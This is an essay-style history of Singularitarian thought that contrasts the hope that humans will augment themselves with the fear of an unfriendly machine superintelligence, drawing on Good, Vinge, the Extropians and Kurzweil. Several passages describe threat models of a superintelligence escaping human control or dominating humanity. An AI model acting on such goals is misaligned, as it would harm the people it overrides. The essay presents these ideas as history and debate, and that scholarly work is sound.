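# Intelligence augmentation and unfriendly superintelligence: two expectations in Singularitarian thought

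## The Singularity and the two expectations about it

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. Some writers use the word more loosely for any very rapid technological change. A Singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and, in the stricter sense of the term, works to bring it about safely. Singularitarians broadly agree that technology will produce minds that outclass those of today's humans, but disagree about whether these will be improved human minds or machine minds.

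One group, which may be called the augmentation camp, expects a gradual transformation in which humans become the greater intelligence or merge with it. Intelligence augmentation, also called intelligence amplification (IA), means raising human intelligence with tools, networks, brain implants, drugs or genetics. Much of the discussion concerns the brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Taken far enough, such a link would lead to merger, the joining of human brains and machine intelligence into one system. A more drastic proposal is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means copying the working of a human brain into software.

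The unfriendly-AI camp expects a separate machine superintelligence to dominate humanity unless people deliberately prevent it. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An AI is unfriendly if its goals conflict with human survival or welfare, whether or not it bears any ill will. Friendly AI is the opposite. Researchers now use "alignment" to mean the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct accord with what people intend or value. The time available for this work depends on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. A "hard" takeoff lasts days or months, and a "soft" one lasts years or decades. Some writers expect a hard takeoff to begin with a seed AI, a program that starts below human level but is built to improve its own design.

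### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Parts of the idea are older than electronic computers. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), an academic collection, traces it back to the English novelist Samuel Butler, whose *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who reject all advanced technology because they fear that machines will evolve past them. The American historian Henry Adams contributed the idea of acceleration. In 1904 he proposed measuring progress by the coal a society consumed, and he later used formulae to place the breaking point at about 2025.

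The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, though the evidence is a single sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In the memorial essay *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, and the sentence does not mention superhuman minds.

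In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any feedback loop in which smarter minds design still smarter minds. The argument assumes that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and later disputes about takeoff are largely about that assumption. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also wanted it built, and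 his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge thought von Neumann had been speaking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that were never properly absorbed. He was more uneasy than Good about the consequences. Good had added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

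He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect

The interface and biological routes to superhuman intelligence work by enhancing humans. The network route also involves humans in part, since the network's users would belong to the intelligence that emerges. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as Intelligence Amplification, and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI.

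All the routes except biology depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years because hardware had been improving steadily. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that window remain.

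### Three schools under one word

Vinge compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Other people soon took the word more literally. In a letter published in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence a few months later, explained how the confusion arose. Some enthusiasts, himself included, had half-seriously speculated about a true mathematical infinity. They imagined that computing speed doubles every two years, and that the researchers behind each doubling are themselves programs running on the newest computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so on paper the curve reaches infinity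 at a definite date. Enthusiasts went on to collect any graph that reached infinity. Yudkowsky noted that one such curve, fitted to world population, reached infinity in 2029 but had nothing to do with intelligence.

He later sorted the various meanings into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

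*Accelerating change* is the school of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because advances help produce further advances, while people expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when technologies, including AI, will arrive.

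*Event horizon* is Vinge's school of thought. Humans have been the smartest minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced every technology so far. On this view, once technology improves on those brains, through interfaces or AI, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version adds that nobody can say how, because a forecaster would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

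*Intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop becomes a runaway process, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 others on average, a single improvement leads to ten in all, including itself, and the chain dies out. If the average is above one, the chain keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

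The core claims fit together well. Accelerating technology brings closer the day when someone can improve on human intelligence, improved intelligence speeds up technology in turn, and a world with smarter minds in it will be strange to the people who live now. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's curve for computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is making a prediction that the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The prediction also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, on which progress would leave the old curve as soon as research ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. And anyone who is confident that an explosion will run to the limits of physics is claiming to know a good deal about what lies past the event horizon.

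The core claims leave open whose intelligence will grow. Yudkowsky's own example of the loop was people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

### Who counts as a Singularitarian

The meaning of "Singularitarian" has shifted too. Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, whom Max More (2001), in a lexicon of their vocabulary, described as people seeking to overcome human limits, live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. More's entry for the Singularity lists nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading together as its driving forces, and at that stage nobody had to choose between augmenting human intelligence and building AI.

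By the end of the decade, the word "Singularitarian" had come to imply action. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the announcement of a mailing list that opened in March 1999, invited members to pool their time, brains, influence and money in order to reach the Singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then made activism part of the definition, describing a Singularitarian as someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky offered a rough scale: helping when a chance comes along counts for 25 per cent, looking for chances for 50, and planning and creating them for 80. He also required a Singularitarian to want the Singularity for everybody. In his view, a person who hoped to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind might bring about a Singularity but did not deserve the name.

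Kurzweil broadened the meaning of "Singularitarian" again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which brought the subject to a wide public and dated the Singularity to about 2045. He used the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others later applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The same entry reports that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

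Transpolitica's more recent *The Singularitarian Stance* defines a Singularitarian by beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. A Singularitarian in this sense thinks that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would transform human life and would be very hard for people to control. On this view, the outcome could be very good or very bad. Someone who expects a superintelligence and wants nobody to build it could meet this definition, but not the definition of 2000, which requires a Singularitarian to find superintelligence desirable and work toward it.

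### Route and outcome

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden and colleagues, scholars outside the movement, wrote that the term "singularity" covers "two distinct and very different scenarios", and they arranged the book accordingly. In one, software minds improve themselves in a runaway cycle and produce an artificial superintelligence. In the other, enhancement technologies turn people into posthumans, who overcome the physical and mental limits of present-day humans. A final group of chapters contains sceptical views of the whole idea.

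The scenarios overlap. The overview cites Vinge's 1993 paper as a source for the artificial scenario, although much of that paper concerns people and their interfaces with computers. Uploads are classed as posthuman because they start as human brains, yet they would run as software. Randal Koene, who argues for uploading in the book, grants that such minds may hold values that humans find alien, but hopes that their origin in human brains will preserve human values in them.

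Dividing the expectations by route also leaves open whether the result would be good or bad. Both optimists and pessimists have expected the Singularity to come through human enhancement, and the same is true of those who expected it to come through machines.

| | Hope for a good outcome | Fear of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Human route** | Kurzweil: biological and non-biological intelligence merge. David Pearce: humans rewrite their own genetic code and abolish suffering. | Vinge, in part: augmented individuals could form a "rather sinister elite". David Roden: superintelligent successors of biological origin could lose humanity's moral heritage. |
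| **Machine route** | Good: human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yudkowsky in 2000: humanity's best chance is to create the Singularity as fast as possible. | Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon: an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. |

Several of these entries need a qualification. Kurzweil's position includes machine intelligence from the start. In a 2001 essay quoted in Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, he wrote that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and he listed merger among the implications. Roden's worry applies to artificial successors as much as to biological ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion but held that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

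The optimists who wanted to build AI are the group most easily forgotten, because many later arguments about machines start from their dangers. Around 2000 Yudkowsky was one of these optimists. In *The Plan to Singularity* he said that AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence, and he set a target date of 2010 but said 2005 would be better. His *Principles* acknowledge that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms. But he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to lead to a short, planet-wide war, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist before anyone could fight it.

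The two camps are therefore types of view, and many people have moved between positions or held several at once. Yudkowsky recalled in the *Principles* that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, though he was already less certain what that would mean for humans. By 2012, in the chapter on Friendly AI he contributed to *Singularity Hypotheses*, he was warning that artificial minds may differ radically from human ones. Vinge never settled on one expectation. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, but in the same paper he listed the physical extinction of the human race as a possibility.

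## The communities that expected people to augment themselves

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The term "intelligence amplification", which Vinge used in 1993, goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby thought that society's problems had outgrown the human mind. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) dismissed the hope that a genius would solve them, since tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. The Romans, he wrote, must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the real advance came when James Watt harnessed natural sources of power. By the 1950s a workman could draw on a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would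 turn an ordinary IQ of 100 into an IQ of a million.

Ashby's design rests on the idea that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Generating candidates is easy, because a long enough random sequence contains every answer. People can amplify their powers of selection by choosing someone or something else to do most of the selecting. Suppose someone chooses between two plumbers, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

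In the full amplifier, people would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine coupled to the economy would keep changing it at random until all the conditions held, and then stop. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which searched about 300,000 random combinations of settings for one that kept four needles steady.

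An economy is much harder to search. A problem with a thousand components and a hundred possible settings for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If each component can be settled separately, however, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one per second they take just over a day. Ashby believed that social and economic problems can often be divided into parts in this way, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately.

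In this scheme, people state a goal, and the machine finds a solution that its designer did not foresee and its users need not understand. Nobody becomes smarter, so by later usage Ashby's amplifier looks more like artificial intelligence than augmentation. His paper appeared in a volume co-edited by John McCarthy, who had just coined the term "artificial intelligence", and at the time the two projects had hardly separated.

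J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, gave humans a larger role. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. On one occasion he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise into comparable form. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that a scientist's output depended largely on clerical work, which machines could do better.

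Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting. The computer had to respond at the speed of conversation, but at the time a user handed a problem to a programmer and waited a week for the printout. Large computers were too expensive for one person to use in this way, so Licklider imagined "thinking centers" in which many users would share a machine over telephone lines.

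Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much significant military thinking by themselves until 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, and that these years should be the most creative and exciting in human intellectual history. He also noted that in some automated systems the remaining operators mostly did jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". So one of the founding texts of augmentation already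 included the idea that machines would end up ahead. It did not suggest that they would be hostile or hard to control, though Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out the most detailed programme of the three in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He began by observing that educated people are already augmented, because they think with physical tools, language and methods that they have trained to use. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A change in one part lets the others change too. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a pen. A writer with one could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange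 them later, and would soon attempt more complicated arguments.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term because he did not plan to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, reasoning that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and the person's native intelligence does not change. He thought a lack of native intelligence seldom held people back.

Engelbart recommended that researchers begin by augmenting computer programmers, because the researchers were programmers too. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own work, then use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan. It resembles the loop that Good described three years later, except that people continue to do the designing. Engelbart also expected smaller gains than Good did. He compared the likely gains to those in personal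 travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, which are very large but not unlimited. In 1968 he showed the public what his group had built, including the mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents. The economist Robin Hanson later used Engelbart's group as a test case for how much such a loop can achieve.

### The Extropians

Engelbart wanted to improve what surrounds the human mind, and the Extropians, who organised in California from the late 1980s, wanted to improve the mind and body too. Their founder, Max More, was born Max O'Connor in Bristol and studied at Oxford. He was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American company Alcor for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and changed his surname to More as a reminder to always improve.

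In 1988 More and another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. They printed 50 copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an account of the movement. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, intelligence augmentation and uploading. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, vitality and opportunity. They started an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, and held their first conference in 1994.

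*The Extropian Principles*, which More revised many times, set out the group's shared attitudes. The 1996 version lists five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order (More, 1996). Self-transformation meant continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement through reason and experiment, at one's own risk. The methods More listed included meditation, accelerated learning, "neurochemical enhancers", computer networks and "soon neural-computer integration". He also expected people to evolve together with their machines, "finally merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". He mentioned the Singularity in one sentence, as something that "some of us" expect.

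None of the three computing pioneers appears on the reading list at the end of the *Principles*. The works More ranked highest include Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction*, in which a woman who distrusts technology accepts one small improvement after another until she is no longer human in any familiar sense. They also include *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought robots would inherit the future, so the same readers met both expectations.

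The movement was small and poor. In *The Tomorrow People*, a report for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people following the email list. The institute's headquarters was a room in More's flat, and More admitted that it was only just getting by. Members included programmers, philosophy graduates and researchers. McClellan also met a woman who made props for science-fiction films, and an Apple employee who checked the company's handheld computer for faults and modelled on the side. Many had come to the movement through cryonics.

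The Extropy Institute got most of its money from its members. In its mission statement, *Extropy Institute*, More (1997) set the annual fee at $95, or $30 for students, and asked benefactors for $500 a year over three years. Prominent scientists spoke at the institute's conferences, although the third, in August 1997, drew only 165 people. Moravec gave the main address in 1994, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1995, and Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, in 1997.

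Gradual, personal transformation seemed plausible to members partly because they had already begun it. They took "smart drugs", which they hoped would improve memory or concentration, practised visualisation, changed their names and signed cryonics contracts. A brain implant could seem like the next step. The Apple employee told McClellan that she was not even thinking about becoming posthuman yet, and was for now pursuing her potential as a human. There is little sign that any of these practices made people much more intelligent, but they made self-improvement a habit.

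The interest in longevity also led people to expect augmentation. Someone who hopes to live for centuries wants to be there when superhuman minds arrive, and preferably to be one of them. A future in which machines replace people is no use to such a person, however brilliant the machines are. Uploading and merging with machines promise that the same individual survives every step. More told McClellan that people would want new bodies, with their brains replaced by "something more effective", and that uploading was not about escaping the body.

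Their politics mattered too, as More rejected central control and expected free individuals and markets to produce order without it. If each person decides which improvements to adopt, society changes through many separate choices, without needing a project to build a single superior mind. James Hughes, a sociologist who wanted a more democratic transhumanism, was less charitable in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). He thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and individuals only had to keep up with the latest technology to survive it and prosper. Hughes had his own politics to promote, but surveys of the list bear out part of his description. In early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, more than 80 per cent were men, and more than half were under 30.

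The same surveys show that most of these Extropians expected a sudden upheaval, even though their ideal was gradual self-improvement. They hoped that steady improvement would leave them ready for it. Asked when the next breakthrough "that will radically reshape the future of humanity" would come, respondents gave an average date of 2017. Only 21 per cent answered that there would be no such event and that all fields would accelerate equally.

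### One list, two camps

*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), an introduction for newcomers, included augmenting intelligence and developing artificial intelligence in the same list of goals. When a critic asked Moravec about the social effects of robots, he answered that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Moravec was then a member of the institute's board, according to Hughes, and he viewed the prospect calmly.

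People who later took opposite sides spent the 1990s on the same email list. doc.surf, a reference site, counts Kurzweil, Minsky, Drexler, Hanson, Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom among its notable members. In 1998 members of the list argued at length about how fast the Singularity would unfold. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the danger of a machine that escapes human control. Hanson still doubted that a single machine would suddenly pull ahead, and became Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on the subject.

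An exchange in October 2000 shows how close the groups still were. A member of the list praised an older version of the *Extropian Principles*, which she had made part of her life and liked to chant. Yudkowsky, signing as a research fellow of the new Singularity Institute, replied that she seemed to value the same qualities as he did and asked what she thought of his *Singularitarian Principles*. He was looking for readers among people who wanted to improve themselves, though he then placed his own hopes in AI.

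A sister organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, also brought in worry about the dangers of technology. Bostrom set it up in 1997 for people who shared the Extropians' interest in enhancement but not always their politics. Its founding declaration, which More helped to write, includes a warning that intelligent life could go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. Its list of frequently asked questions includes the concern that intelligence amplification might at first be affordable only to the rich, who would then grow richer still. Hughes found that members of the Extropian mailing list generally dismissed such worries, seeing the problems as easy to fix or the risks as worth taking. By 2002 the association had about 1,500 basic members, and the Extropy Institute had joined it as an affiliate.

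More's views had also shifted. In version 3.0 of his *Principles*, he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and "self-direction", and gave more weight to the rule of law and responsibility toward others. Hughes noted that most people on the list remained firm libertarians.

### Kurzweil's readers and institutions

Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger public. He had made his name with reading machines for the blind and electronic musical instruments, and he wrote as an inventor who needed to know which technologies would be ready when his products were. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* gave readers growth curves and dated forecasts that formed a timetable for the merger of humans and machines. In 2001 he launched KurzweilAI.net, which published technology news and essays, including some by authors who disagreed with him.

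Kurzweil's health books described what readers could do in the meantime. *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), written with the physician Terry Grossman, sets out three "bridges". Diet, supplements and existing medicine should keep readers alive until biotechnology can slow or reverse ageing, and biotechnology should keep them alive until nanotechnology can rebuild their bodies and brains. Like the Extropians' programme, the plan appeals because it starts with ordinary habits and leads to extraordinary results without any obvious break. It works only if each new technology arrives before the previous one stops keeping the reader alive, which nobody can guarantee for a reader of a given age.

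The futurist John Smart brought Kurzweil's readers together with people from other schools at his Accelerating Change conferences, held at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005. Unlike More and Kurzweil, Vinge (2005) recommended augmentation as a safety measure when he spoke at the last conference. He feared a hard takeoff, which he thought could be over in less than 100 hours and might give no more warning than an avalanche. Augmentation might not slow events down, but it could help researchers keep up with them and keep some control. With the internet, it could also let large numbers of thoughtful people give advice. Vinge also passed on a friend's objection that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, whereas designed machines need not, and he accepted that this was a real danger.

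In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with Google among the early backers. It awarded no degrees. About 40 students took the first nine-week summer course, working in teams on business ideas that might help a billion people within ten years. The Extropy Institute had never had this kind of money or premises. The subject had changed too. Most of the teaching was about what entrepreneurs could do with fast-improving technologies, and a student could complete the course without forming any view on superhuman minds. Singularity University later bought the Singularity Summit, a conference series started by the Singularity Institute.

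### After the movement

The Extropy Institute's board closed it in 2006 and declared its mission "essentially completed", a generous verdict given that it had wanted to abolish ageing and expand human intelligence. One of its two founders later defended it more modestly in a comment on the newsletter of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress. A writer had written that the community broke up without directly accomplishing much, and the founder replied that people from it had created Bitcoin and helped to develop AI and neural networks. Nobody has established who invented Bitcoin, but members of the Extropian mailing list such as Nick Szabo and Hal Finney did important early work on digital money. The founder also said that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, long before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of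 the movement.

The World Transhumanist Association has been called Humanity+ since 2008, as Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* records. Max More ran Alcor for most of the 2010s. Vinge died in 2024, the same year Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* and again predicted that humans would merge with AI. Singularity University has become a company that mainly teaches executives.

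By 2025, the augmentation camp no longer had a common meeting place like the Extropians' list of the 1990s. The expectation that people would augment themselves survives mostly among Kurzweil's readers, in the longevity movement and in some of the companies that build brain implants. The technical work has never depended on people who share that expectation. Vinge pointed out in 2005 that thousands of researchers were working on intelligence amplification and that many of them never thought about the Singularity.

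## The case for gradual augmentation

### The easier road

One advantage of augmentation is that the work does not depend on belief in the Singularity. In 1993 Vinge noted that companies were already putting great effort into portable access to computers because the economic advantages were plain.

Vinge also thought augmentation would be easier than pure AI because it starts with a working mind, in which evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. Building a mind from nothing would require first finding out what a human mind is, and then making a machine with all of its features. Vinge offered two biological precedents, which he admitted were conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that evolution owes much to mutualism, in which organisms benefit one another.

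Vinge counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Most of the projects he proposed needed no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give it, and office networks to make groups more effective than their members. The Internet was progressing fastest of all.

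Connecting computers directly to the brain is harder. Vinge thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to people disabled by strokes. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a channel without taking over an existing sense would be much harder still. Vinge's best idea was to experiment on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

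AI developers have since trained large language models on huge amounts of text without first working out what people are, a step Vinge thought unavoidable. His example of the optic nerve also shows that a brain can work very well and still be hard to extend. His argument holds up better for tools outside the body, where his generous standard applies, but that standard does not distinguish a person who has become more capable from one who has access to a capable machine.

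### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case rests on his law of accelerating returns. As he summarised it in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so each stage passes more quickly than the last. He thinks each "paradigm", his word for a particular method of solving a problem, starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a new paradigm then continues the exponential trend, as transistors did when vacuum tubes stopped improving. In 2005 he expected improvement in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020, and thought carbon nanotubes were the most likely replacement.

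He gives a simple mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people to gain knowledge faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to the amount that already exists, so it grows exponentially, with W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

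Suppose c₁ is 1, c₂ is 0.35 per year and knowledge starts at 1 unit. Knowledge grows at first by 0.35 units a year. By the time it reaches 2 units, computing power has also doubled, so knowledge grows by 0.7 units a year. Each doubling takes about two years, and after twenty years knowledge is about 1,100 times its starting level.

In Kurzweil's historical data, computing power grew even faster than this. By his reckoning, it doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. To account for the change, he added the resources that the economy devotes to computers, N, which increase as computers become more useful. He assumed that these resources also grow exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The percentage growth rate, which was constant in the simple model, now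 rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

If c₃ is 1 and c₄ is 0.07, resources double about every ten years. With the other numbers as before, the two versions of the model give these results:

| Years from the start | Knowledge, constant resources | Knowledge, growing resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 33 | 159 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 4.3 million |

In the right-hand column the doubling time falls from two years to one year after a decade, and to six months after two decades.

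Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to the computing power that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. His curve is log₁₀S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11, where S is the number of calculations per second. For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, which he estimated was enough to reproduce the functions of one human brain. He expected the same capacity to cost one cent by about 2037, and $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049. He estimated that simulating every connection between a brain's neurons in detail would take about a thousand times as much computing as reproducing its functions.

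Kurzweil chose the form of his curve and its three constants after seeing the data, so a good fit to the twentieth century is weak evidence about the twenty-first. The idea of successive paradigms also makes his forecast hard to refute, because anyone can say that a stalled technology is merely waiting for its replacement. Someone who extrapolated from the Moon landing of 1969 would have expected large lunar bases, and nobody built them. The forecaster Theodore Modis objects that real growth tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. By his calculation, a process that has reached the "knee" where Kurzweil expects an explosion will grow only about a hundredfold more.

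In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess disputes the acceleration itself. Kurzweil held that the whole twentieth century amounted to only twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that people would achieve as much again in fourteen years and then in seven. If the intervals keep halving, 14 + 7 + 3½ + … adds up to 28 years, so unlimited progress would have to occur before 2028, which Bess finds absurd. The objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's formal model, because a double exponential becomes enormous but never infinite at any particular date. Kurzweil considered a steeper rule, dW/dt = W², which reaches infinity in a finite time, but rejected it because matter and energy seem to be finite.

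Kurzweil's best answer to the charge that he chose his curves after the fact is that he also published dates in advance. In 1999 he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. In RIA Novosti's Russian profile *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he recalls that Stanford University then held a conference of about 1,000 people to discuss the forecast, and that they thought it would take a hundred years. At the end of 2026, his date looks much better than theirs. By his own count, his predictions have been 86 per cent accurate. A good record makes a forecaster worth listening to, but it does not make the outcome certain. Yet *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

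### From faster computers to smarter people

None of this shows that cheaper computing will make anybody smarter. For that, Kurzweil relied on brain science. He argued that the best way to build machine intelligence was to understand human intelligence first, and that brain scanners were also improving exponentially. He expected tiny robots to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s, and researchers to have an effective model of human intelligence by the middle of that decade. He thought the same knowledge would help engineers connect brains to machines.

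The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with understanding it. Machines for reading DNA had become faster and cheaper at an exponential rate, but biologists' understanding of genetics had grown slowly. The history of AI since then has strengthened his objection, because developers built highly capable systems without first working out how the brain produces thought. Their success supports Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but it also means that forecasters can no longer treat progress in AI as a sign that human augmentation is on schedule, as he had.

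### The merger

*The Singularity Is Near* and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, give the same main dates. Kurzweil predicts that AI will match human intelligence in 2029. During the 2030s, he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer layer in which people do most of their conscious thinking, to computers in the cloud. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian report on his forecasts, adds that this would not require surgery. Kurzweil compares the result to having a smartphone inside one's head, so that the answer to a question comes to mind. By 2045, his date for the Singularity, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a million times, though he has also put the figure at a billion.

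He thinks the process has already begun. People leave a growing trail of messages, photographs and videos, and he expects developers to turn these into convincing digital copies of particular people by the end of the 2020s. He calls such a copy "You 2", according to *„Profetul” singularității*, Mediafax's Romanian account of his timetable.

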